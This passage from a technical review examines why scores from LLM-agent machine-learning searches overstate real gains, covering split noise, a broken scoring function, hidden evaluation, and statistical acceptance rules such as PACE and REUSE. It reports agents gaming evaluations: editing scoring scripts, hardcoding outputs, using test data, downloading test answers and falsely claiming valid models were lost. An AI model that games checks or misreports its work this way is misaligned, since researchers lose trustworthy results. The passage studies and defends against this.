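| Agent changed the metric | About 84% | About 80% |
| Agent trained on the validation labels | About 84% | 84% |

The numbers are idealised, and a real gap may have several causes at once. Someone also has to read the code and the record of the run, because scores alone are not enough to tell a bug from a deliberate change to the metric, or ordinary overfitting from training on the validation labels.

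The starting program also needs to be scored on both the validation and test data. If it too scores four points lower on the test data, the search did not create the gap. The test data may be harder, as the new ImageNet images probably were. A team that saves its incumbents can measure the gap at several points in the run and see whether it grows.

Each cause has a different remedy. Overfitting requires new validation data or fewer evaluations on the old data. New data will not fix a faulty scoring script, and will only partly help if every candidate has its own split.

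### The effect of changing splits

Sharing a validation set protects a comparison from luck that affects both candidates equally, but that protection disappears if each candidate has its own set. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the true accuracies of two programs, $\delta$ the difference between them, and $q$ the fraction of examples that exactly one of them gets right. With $n$ validation examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

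$$\sqrt{\frac{q-\delta^{2}}{n}}\ \text{ on the same examples,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}\ \text{ on separate examples.}$$

Suppose two versions of a program have true accuracies of 80% and 81%, and on 4% of examples one version is right and the other is wrong. If both are scored on the same 2,000 validation examples, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, and the worse version wins about 1% of the time. If each is scored on a separate set of 2,000 examples, the standard deviation rises to 1.25 points, and the worse version wins about 21% of the time.

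Random splits of the same dataset overlap, so the real effect is somewhat smaller. Full cross-validation also reduces it, because it validates on every example once, however the program forms the folds. But an agent that writes its own evaluation may use five folds in one program and a single split in the next.

A lucky score can also harm the search long after the experiment that produced it. If a program with a true accuracy of 80% scores 84%, a later program with a true accuracy of 82% will probably score lower and be rejected. The search may reject several real improvements this way until another lucky score replaces the first.

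### A bug that gave every prediction a perfect score

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug from a competition to predict whether the first of two chatbots won a comparison, the second won, or they tied. The competition scored predictions by log loss, for which lower is better and zero is perfect. The agent's program stored the correct answers as text, such as "winner_model_a", but gave the scoring function 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function found no matches and returned a loss of 0.0 for any predictions.

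No correct program can beat 0.0, so a search that selects programs by this score will keep the faulty program as its incumbent until the budget runs out. New validation data would not reveal the mistake, because the function would return 0.0 on that data too.

A test with useless predictions would have caught the scoring error. A program that gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third has a log loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, whatever the correct answers are. If the scoring code returns anything else, it is wrong. A similar test for accuracy shuffles the correct labels and checks that the score falls to chance level. Both tests take seconds and need no model training.

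### AIRA₂'s hidden and fixed evaluation

Largely the same team at Meta later disputed its own explanation. In the AIRA₂ paper, Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy and inconsistent evaluation caused the decline, not overfitting to the validation data. They tested this with a procedure they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It divides the labelled data at random into three parts before the search begins, and uses the same division for every candidate and every repeat of the search:

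| Share of the labelled data | Use | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Training | Examples and labels |
| 10% | Scoring candidates during the search | The score, but not the labels |
| 10% | Choosing the final program after the search | Nothing |

A separate container calculates the scores, so a bug in the agent's own validation code cannot raise them. The final choice depends on data that had no influence on the search. One drawback is that AIRA₂ never trains on the 20% of labelled data it sets aside, not even for the final submission. Another is that a person has to prepare the three parts for each task.

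To measure the effect, the team ran AIRA₂ without the procedure on the same 30 MLE-bench competitions. In that version, the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. The results are mean percentile ranks:

| Time | With hidden, fixed evaluation | With self-reported scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

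The paper's text reports smaller gains than these scores imply (13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72). The procedure made a large difference on either set of figures. With it, the agent kept improving after the first day, while the version with self-reported scores did not.

### Does the experiment show that noise was to blame?

The comparison changes several things at once. Without the procedure, the agents can see the validation labels, vary the splits and calculate their own scores, and they have no separate data for the final choice. They may also test fewer candidates, since five-fold cross-validation trains five models for each score. Any of these differences could account for part of the 15 to 20 points.

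The difference was already 16.5 points after three hours and grew by only 3.2 points over the next 69 hours, with standard errors of about 4 points on each score. Gradual overfitting during a long search therefore cannot explain most of the difference. Noisy splits and bugs could, because they affect the first candidates as much as later ones, but so could the extra training time for cross-validation.

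The scores in the table also show little of the decline that the experiment was meant to explain. Between 24 and 72 hours, the mean rank with self-reported scores fell by half a point, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The later part of the search looks flat on these figures, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues report an earlier peak followed by a decline.

A second comparison tests for overfitting more directly. In the searches with hidden evaluation, the team chose the final program in two ways: by its score on the data that had guided the search, and by its score on the separate selection data. If the search had overfitted the data that guided it, using the selection data should have picked clearly better programs. The difference was marginal, and test results improved throughout the 72 hours with either method. After 24 hours, the chosen programs were about 4 percentile points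 behind those with the best test scores, and some of that gap is luck on the test set.

This is good evidence that AIRA₂ did not seriously overfit a fixed, hidden validation set in 72 hours, and it agrees with the Kaggle results and those of Bertran and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about the agents that Toledo and colleagues studied, because those agents had access to the validation labels. Such an agent can use the labels by mistake, for example by calculating a feature from the whole dataset before splitting it. That would be real overfitting. Hiding the labels would prevent it, and fixing the split would prevent noise.

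A clearer test would change one thing at a time. For example, the agents could keep the labels and report their own scores, but every program would have to use the same split. If performance recovered, noisy splits would be the likely cause. A less expensive option is to score all the saved programs from the old runs on one new dataset. This would show whether the later programs were worse or whether the search had chosen badly among good ones, but not which programs the search would have written if its scores had been more reliable.

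### Gaps measured in FML-bench

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test scores when agents could not alter the evaluation. It ran six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, three times per task, with up to 100 experiments per run. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same software for editing and running code. They saw only validation scores, and after the search ended the benchmark tested the highest-scoring program.

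Zou and colleagues express each improvement as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. For accuracy, 0.01 is one percentage point. They define the gap as the absolute difference between the improvement on validation data and the improvement on test data:

| Agent | Mean improvement on test data | Mean gap | Gap as a share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 | 13% |
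| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 | 17% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 | 15% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 | 30% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 0.132 | 0.036 | 27% |
| AIRA, tree-search version | 0.132 | 0.040 | 30% |

On average, then, the improvements were several times as large as the gaps, but some tasks had much smaller gains. On one image-classification task, no agent improved accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points on average, which is less than any of the mean gaps in the table. Gaps may also be smaller on such tasks, but an average across all 18 tasks cannot show whether they are.

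The gap is defined here as an absolute difference, so it is positive whether validation scores were too high or too low, and pure noise also produces a gap. Normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.042 would give an average absolute gap of 0.033, the figure for autoresearch, even if the validation scores were not biased upwards. The average signed difference would be more useful for diagnosis, because it would be near zero for pure noise and positive for a search that had overfitted.

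The definition can also understate the gap, because Zou and colleagues count any result below the starting program as an improvement of zero. If a program gained 0.05 on validation data and lost 0.03 on test data, the recorded gap would be 0.05 instead of 0.08.

Across the 324 runs, the size of the gap had no significant correlation with the final improvement ($\rho=0.097$, $p=0.080$). Gaps may still be harmful, because tasks with room for large improvements may also have larger gaps, which would hide any harm within each task. The benchmark also measures the gap only at the end of a run, so it cannot show whether the gap was growing.

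### Evaluation gaming in AGENT4SCI's pilot study

Unlike a classical optimiser, an agent that edits code can rewrite the metric or look up the answers. Zhong and colleagues saw this in the pilot study for AGENT4SCI, their test of whether agents can improve published scientific models. They gave an agent the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks and asked it to raise the reported score. On five of the 12, it gamed the evaluation in at least one of these ways:

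| Kind of gaming | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Tested on a favourable part of the test set and reported the score as the main result |
| Test-set contamination | Used test data to choose models or hyperparameters, or studied the errors on it |
| Metric manipulation | Invented its own evaluation, declared the official metric wrong, or edited the scoring script |
| Direct hardcoding | Wrote the final outputs into the code, copied old predictions, or falsely said that valid models had been lost |

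Zhong and colleagues do not assume that the agent intended to deceive. Scientific code often lacks a clearly defined metric, a fixed split or a complete evaluation script. An agent that has to fill these gaps may choose whatever gives the best score, much as a careless researcher might.

These cases would not necessarily produce a gap between validation and test scores, because the agent could access the test data and its headline figure was supposedly a test score. A team that compared only the two reported numbers would have seen nothing wrong. To detect the problem, it would have needed to run the official evaluation itself.

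For the main study, the researchers rebuilt every task before an agent started work, fixing the data splits and keeping the test data out of the agent's reach. For two benchmarks, they had to take a validation set from the training data to avoid using test data to choose between saved models. Two reviewers checked each task. After each run, a separate agent scored the model, and an auditing agent looked for the four kinds of gaming.

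The auditing agent flagged none of the runs. It used Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as one of the agents under test, so the team had three other agents recheck half of each agent's runs. They also found nothing. Auditors from all three model families had caught every known case in the pilot. People checked a sample of the clean runs and agreed with the verdicts.

The main study had 100 runs, with four agents each attempting 25 tasks. Even if the auditors missed nothing, finding no cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The auditors may also have missed cases subtler than those in the pilot. The new setup removed most of the opportunities for dishonesty, so the result does not show that the agents became more honest. The team introduced all the safeguards together, so the study does not show how much each contributed.

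### Cheating that leaves no gap

Hidden test data offers little protection if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA₂ on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When the team read the code behind those results, they found problems with five:

| Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | Downloaded the test answers and built a table to look them up |
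| Resolving pronouns | Trained on a public file that the benchmark used as its test set |
| Writing code | Used a pretrained model that had probably seen the benchmark |
| Comparing sentences (two tasks) | Started from models that others had trained on nearly the same task |

AIRA₂ scored a perfect 1.0 on the financial questions, where the previous best was 0.78. The sentence tasks are a milder problem because choosing a suitable pretrained model is normal practice, although the result then reflects the model's pretraining more than the agent's research.

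NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. This can raise the test score itself, so comparing test and validation scores may not reveal the problem. A very large improvement is a warning sign, but AIRA₂ also reduced the error by 29% on a molecular task where the team found no problem, and the only way to tell which result was genuine was to inspect the code.

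The six results without problems came mostly from tasks where the agent trained its models from scratch, such as predicting molecular properties. The five with problems all involved language or code, for which pretrained models and copies of the benchmark data are easy to download. A team can block downloads during the search, but this also removes tools researchers normally use, and it does not erase what a pretrained model has already memorised. Using unpublished data avoids both drawbacks.

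### Measuring how often agents cheat

Any measured rate of cheating depends on what counts as cheating and how reliably the testers detect it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. In its own tests, a language model reads the record of each run and labels the violations. UK AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but its tool for reviewing the records may also have missed some.

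Even a low rate can matter in a search, because the search keeps the highest score. Suppose a team launches 100 independent runs and each has a 1% chance of cheating. The chance that at least one run cheats is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

If each run independently has a 5% chance of cheating, a search of 90 or more runs has over a 99% chance of including at least one that cheats. If cheating raises the score by more than honest work does, the search will probably select a run that cheated, even though almost all the others were honest. An audit of a few random runs would probably miss it, so auditors should start with the highest-scoring candidates.

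## Deciding which improvements to accept

A search can select a false improvement even if no candidate cheats. Such a change raises the validation score by luck but brings no gain on the underlying task. A team can guard against this while it scores candidates, when it picks the winner or after the search ends. Each safeguard has a cost:

| Choice | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs with new seeds | Averages out luck in training | Several times the compute per candidate |
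| Compare on the same examples | Cancels luck that both candidates share | Saving the incumbent's predictions |
| Reshuffle the splits | Stops one odd split from favouring a whole group of candidates | Noisier comparisons between any two candidates |
| Select by a surrogate's prediction | Discounts a high score that similar settings do not share | Needs a surrogate |
| Stop early | Leaves less time to fit noise | May miss later gains |
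| Hold back a selection set | Picks the winner on fresh data | Less data for the search |
| Test once at the end | Measures the result without selection bias | Data that the search can never use |

### Repeating runs with new seeds

Suppose that rerunning a program with a new seed changes its accuracy with a standard deviation of $s$. If a team runs each of two programs $r$ times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/r}$. With $s=0.2$ points, reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes eight runs of each program, so with the same compute the search can test only an eighth as many candidates as it could with one run each.

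Rerunning only the candidates that appear to beat the incumbent takes less compute than rerunning every candidate. The team should then judge them by the new runs alone, because they may have been selected for a lucky first score. New seeds don't correct for luck in the choice of validation examples, since every run uses the same ones.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows what can happen when a search ignores noise between runs. In one experiment, a language model proposed changes to the prompt of another, which solved school mathematics problems. The second model chose its words partly at random, so the same prompt could score differently each time. A rule that kept every change that raised the score on 40 problems accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 new problems, with the randomness switched off, 72–100% of the accepted changes brought no gain. This noise came from generating answers,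 not from training, but an agent that trains each candidate only once has a similar problem.

### Comparing candidates on the same examples

Scoring two programs on the same examples requires no extra training and can make the comparison far more reliable, as the earlier calculation for changing splits showed. Only the examples that exactly one program gets right help to show which is better.

PACE, the acceptance rule that ZayxShawn proposes, treats each of these examples as a bet. The candidate starts with a wealth of 1, which is multiplied by 1.5 when the candidate is right and the incumbent is wrong, and by 0.5 when the reverse is true. The search accepts the candidate if its wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^{8}\approx 25.6$, but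 a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

The 5% limit holds even though the search checks the wealth after every example and stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. An ordinary significance test checked this way would lose its guarantee.

In a second experiment, the starting prompt contained one harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. PACE accepted only that change in all five runs with each of two models. The simple rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of those acceptances were false. A paired test with a fixed number of examples did as well as PACE, so stopping early reduced the amount of evaluation but did not improve the decisions.

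PACE can miss small gains. With bets of this size, a candidate's wealth shrinks in the long run unless it wins at least 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 55% is a real improvement, but PACE will usually reject it however many examples are available. Smaller bets would help, but PACE would then need more examples to reach a decision.

### Reshuffling the splits

Paired comparison requires a fixed validation set. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) instead drew a new random split for every candidate. This makes each comparison noisier but can still lead to a better final choice than a fixed set would.

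If a fixed validation set happens to suit heavily regularised models, they will all look good and the search will probably return one of them. Using a new split for each evaluation gives the candidates near the true optimum separate chances of a good score. New splits help when many candidates are nearly as good as the best one and the noise differs between them, but they hurt when the noise affects all candidates alike, because a fixed split would cancel it.

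Nagler and colleagues tested reshuffling in the experiments that Schneider and colleagues later used to study the causes of overtuning. With a single split and ROC AUC as the score, it brought the final models close to those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with about a fifth of the training. It had little effect on cross-validation, which already uses every example for validation. With log loss and little data, it usually made results worse. Two Bayesian optimisers also benefited from reshuffling, although the paper's theory covers only a fixed list of candidates.

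For the random searches with a single split and ROC AUC, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23%. The search chose better models, reducing test regret by 0.6 points, but their validation scores became more optimistic, widening the validation–test gap by 5.5 points.

Reshuffling is harder to use with an LLM agent. An agent that reads its training data would eventually see almost every label, because an example held out in one split is training data in the next. A greedy search would also compare each new program with an incumbent that may have scored well only because its split was easy.

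### Selecting by a surrogate's prediction

A Bayesian optimiser can return the setting with the best predicted score (the surrogate's posterior mean) instead of the best observed score. If one setting scores 84% but its close neighbours score about 80%, the surrogate will predict less than 84% for it, because much of the gap is probably luck. The optimiser may then return a setting that scored 83% and has neighbours at 82% and 83%.

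Selecting by the surrogate's posterior mean takes almost no extra compute once the surrogate exists. In 2018, Lévesque tuned support vector machines, a classical kind of classifier, on 118 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque found that reshuffling improved the final models and that selecting by posterior mean could improve them further.

Most LLM agents have no surrogate, and it is unclear which programs would count as neighbours. Rerunning the few highest-scoring programs is a rough substitute.

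### Stopping early

If a search fits more noise the longer it runs, it may help to stop it sooner. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen et al., 2021) derives a stopping rule from a bound on the incumbent's true error. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in any candidate's validation score, and $r$ the amount by which the search could still lower the validation error. The incumbent's true error is at most $2\epsilon+r$ above the best possible. Once $r$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, continuing the search has little benefit.

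Neither quantity is known, so the rule estimates both. For $r$, it takes the surrogate's pessimistic estimate for the best setting so far and subtracts its most optimistic estimate for any setting. For $\epsilon$, it uses the standard deviation of the cross-validation score, whose variance is roughly

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{n_{\text{val}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s_{\text{cv}}^{2},$$

where $s_{\text{cv}}$ is the standard deviation between the $k$ folds, and $n_{\text{val}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of validation and training examples in each fold. With ten folds and $s_{\text{cv}}=2$ points, the search stops when it could gain at most 0.92 points.

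Makarova and colleagues report that their stopping rule gives a better trade-off between computing time and test error than simpler rules do. The rule saves compute, but it may also stop a search that would have found something better. Schneider and colleagues found that it had only a small effect on overtuning, reducing its relative size by about a quarter in the cases where overtuning occurred. They tested the rule only with five-fold cross-validation, which had already removed much of the overtuning.

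The usual alternative for an agent without a surrogate is to stop after a set number of experiments without progress. Nobody knows the right number in advance, and AIRA₂ was still improving after three days.

### Holding back a selection set

Instead of stopping the search, a team can let it run and choose between the final candidates on data the search did not use. Lévesque tested this too and found that it made the final models worse. Schneider and colleagues explain that holding out a separate set leaves less data for the search.

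A small selection set may also be too noisy to help. Suppose two finalists disagree in correctness on 4% of examples, and one has a true accuracy one percentage point higher. With 200 selection examples, the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the worse finalist scores higher about a quarter of the time. AIRA₂ set aside a tenth of its labelled data for the final choice and gained only marginally from it.

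ML-Plan, an AutoML tool, instead uses more compute. It searches using part of the training data, then reshuffles the full training set and re-evaluates the best candidates on it.

### Testing once at the end

Researchers use a selection set to choose among candidates, and a final test set, like Auto-WEKA's, only to measure the chosen one. If they resume the search after a disappointing test result, they are using the test set as another validation set.

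*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to check gains found by LLM agents. The agents tried to improve a strong model that predicts 36 properties of molecules, such as how quickly the liver breaks down a drug. Each search let them change only the input features, only the model or only the training data. Software restored all the other files before each trial, so every gain came from the part being searched. After the search, the team retrained each selected program and tested it on labels the agents had never read.

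The table gives the average percentage improvement over the original model, first on validation data and then on test data. For each property, the last column uses whichever kind of change did best on validation data.

| Benchmark | Features | Model | Training data | Best kind for each property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 properties) | 1.3 → 0.1 | 4.1 → 0.3 | 3.2 → 1.3 | 5.4 → 1.3 |
| MoleculeNet (10) | 2.0 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 2.3 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
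| Polaris (4) | 2.8 → −1.4 | 6.6 → 4.2 | 2.2 → −1.9 | 6.6 → 4.2 |

The combined programs improved on all three benchmarks, but much of the validation gain disappeared on the test sets. On TDC, the model changes had the higher validation score, but new training data did better on the test. Ning and colleagues attribute the lost gain from the model changes to selecting the best of 100 trials on small validation sets. They found the same gap between validation and test scores in programs from earlier in that search, so it did not come from gradual overfitting late in the run.

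In Polaris, the agents added measurements from other laboratories' experiments, which raised the validation score but lowered the test score, probably because the extra data did not match the test molecules. A filter had already removed molecules that appeared in the test set and rejected three whole files that contained 64–89% of the test molecules for a property. This prevented leakage but did not ensure that the remaining measurements were suitable.

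The team also compared the agent's model changes on Polaris with the AutoML tool FLAML, giving both the same number of trials. FLAML improved the test score by 1.0%, or 0.6% when it used the original model's scaling of the target values. The agent improved the score by 4.2%, but its program averaged several models trained with different seeds, while FLAML returned a single model. Some of the difference may therefore come from averaging, which an AutoML tool could also do.

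A final test can show that a program improved without showing which changes helped. Ning and colleagues could partly answer that question from their separate searches, but each winning program still contained many edits.

### REUSE

To certify each accepted change separately, a search has to test many candidates on the same data. Sun and colleagues published REUSE, a method for doing this, in September 2026. With a probability of at least 95%, every change REUSE accepts during a run is a real improvement over the program it replaces.

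Each round has three steps:

1. The agent proposes up to $K$ candidates, using development data and the earlier decisions to accept or reject.
2. REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent on a fixed evaluation set, using a paired sign test.
3. If at least one candidate passes, REUSE accepts the one with the largest gain. The agent learns only which candidate won, if any.

The sign test ignores every example on which both programs are right or both are wrong. Suppose that $M$ examples remain, and the candidate is the one that is right on $n_{+}$ of them. If it were no better than the incumbent, its wins would be at best like heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is therefore

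$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_{+}\big),$$

the chance of at least $n_{+}$ heads.

The agent sees no scores, so the evaluation set can influence the next candidates only through the sequence of decisions. This extends the idea of one-bit feedback, with a separate test for every accepted change. If a run has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$, the acceptances could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ combinations of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time. That makes $\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p}$ possible histories, each leading to $K$ new candidates. REUSE divides its total error budget $\alpha$ among all of them, which leaves each candidate with

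$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The factor $1/[t(t+1)]$ sums to one over all rounds $t$, and $1/[(p+1)(p+2)]$ sums to one over all numbers of acceptances $p$, so the total chance of an error never exceeds $\alpha$. Correcting only for the number of tests would not cover candidates that the agent designed in response to earlier results.

Take round 50 after three acceptances, with eight candidates and $\alpha=0.05$. There are $\binom{49}{3}\times 8^{3}$, or about 9.4 million, possible histories, and each candidate's share of the budget is

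$$\delta_{50,3}=\frac{0.05}{(50\times 51)\times(4\times 5)\times 18{,}424\times 8^{4}}\approx 1.3\times 10^{-14}.$$

REUSE spends half of this on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. If the two programs disagree in correctness on a fraction $d$ of $n$ examples, the smallest gain it can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

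If the programs disagree on 10% of 10,000 examples, the required improvement is 2.6 percentage points. The candidate has to win about 628 of the roughly 1,000 disagreements, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level would require about 526.

The threshold rises during the search, as the same formula shows for eight candidates and 10% disagreement:

| Stage of the search | 2,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
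|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 50, nothing accepted yet | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Round 50, three changes accepted | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Round 200, six changes accepted | 7.6 points | 3.4 points |

Late in a search, most gains are far smaller than this. An agent can still make progress by combining several small changes on development data and submitting them together.

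The guarantee requires an evaluation set that is a random sample from the target task and has not influenced the agent in any other way. It applies to the trained model, not to the idea behind it. If a lucky seed produces a better model, REUSE can correctly accept it, even though training the same program again might bring no gain.

### Testing REUSE

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one dataset, Covertype, which is used to predict forest type from measurements such as elevation and soil. In each round, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine learning pipeline. The researchers ran each method 30 times, for 200 rounds per run, with each size of evaluation set. They counted an accepted change as false if it did not improve performance on 50,000 further examples.

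REUSE was compared with three other rules. One accepted the best candidate whenever its score beat the incumbent's. A PACE-style rule tested every candidate at the 5% level with a fixed number of examples. A Bonferroni-style rule divided the 5% equally among the 1,600 candidates a run could test.

| Rule | Evaluation examples | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy |
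|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| PACE-style | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |
| Best candidate | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 points |
| PACE-style | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 points |

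With 2,000 examples, REUSE matched the final gain of the best-candidate rule and accepted no false improvements, but much of this success depended on having a large development set. REUSE built up changes on a development set of 20,000 examples before testing them on the evaluation set, which it used only about four times per run in a later set of ten runs. The other rules tested candidates on the evaluation set in every round. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test one candidate in every round, it accepted only one change per run with 2,000 examples.

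The equal averages also hide differences between runs. With 2,000 examples, four of the 30 REUSE runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run of any other method gained more than 7.44. The other 26 REUSE runs gained 6.5 points on average. The later ten runs with the same settings gained an average of 6.4 points.

REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain by comparing the final program directly with the first one. This lower bound averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 points with 10,000.

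### When false improvements matter

On Covertype, false improvements did little damage to the final model. With 2,000 examples, the worst change that the best-candidate rule accepted lowered the score by 0.89 points, and later gains made up for such losses. In 22 of the rule's 30 runs, the final gain was between 7.0 and 7.4 points, which suggests that many different sequences of changes in this small search space lead to similarly good models. Someone who needs only the final model could reasonably use this simple rule and test the result once.

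False improvements matter more to someone who wants to know which changes worked. With 2,000 examples, nearly one in five changes that the best-candidate rule accepted brought no measurable gain. A researcher who reused all the accepted changes in another project would include these too. Some changes also have drawbacks that the score leaves out, such as more complicated code or slower predictions, and these remain even if accuracy doesn't change.

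The problem also grows as real improvements become rare. Suppose a search tests 100 changes at the 5% level, and the test detects 80% of the real improvements. If ten changes are real improvements and the rest have no effect, the search will accept, on average, eight real improvements and 4.5 false ones. If only one is real, it will accept 0.8 real improvements and about five false ones, so about 86% of the accepted changes will be false. A limit on errors per candidate, such as PACE's, does not prevent this.

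In ZayxShawn's experiment, the simple rule kept changing the prompts even when no large improvement was available. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy on average, while the largest lost nothing. In the experiment with one known improvement, false changes made the results vary more between runs. The largest model gained 74 points with PACE (standard deviation 4) and 54 points with the simple rule (standard deviation 30).

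A strict acceptance rule can do more harm than the errors it prevents. With 2,000 examples on Covertype, the Bonferroni-style rule accepted no false improvements but achieved only a third of the simple rule's gain. If development data is plentiful, a team can accept small changes freely on that data and apply the strict test only to the combined program. The test will show whether the combination helped, but the team will have to remove the changes one at a time to find out which mattered.
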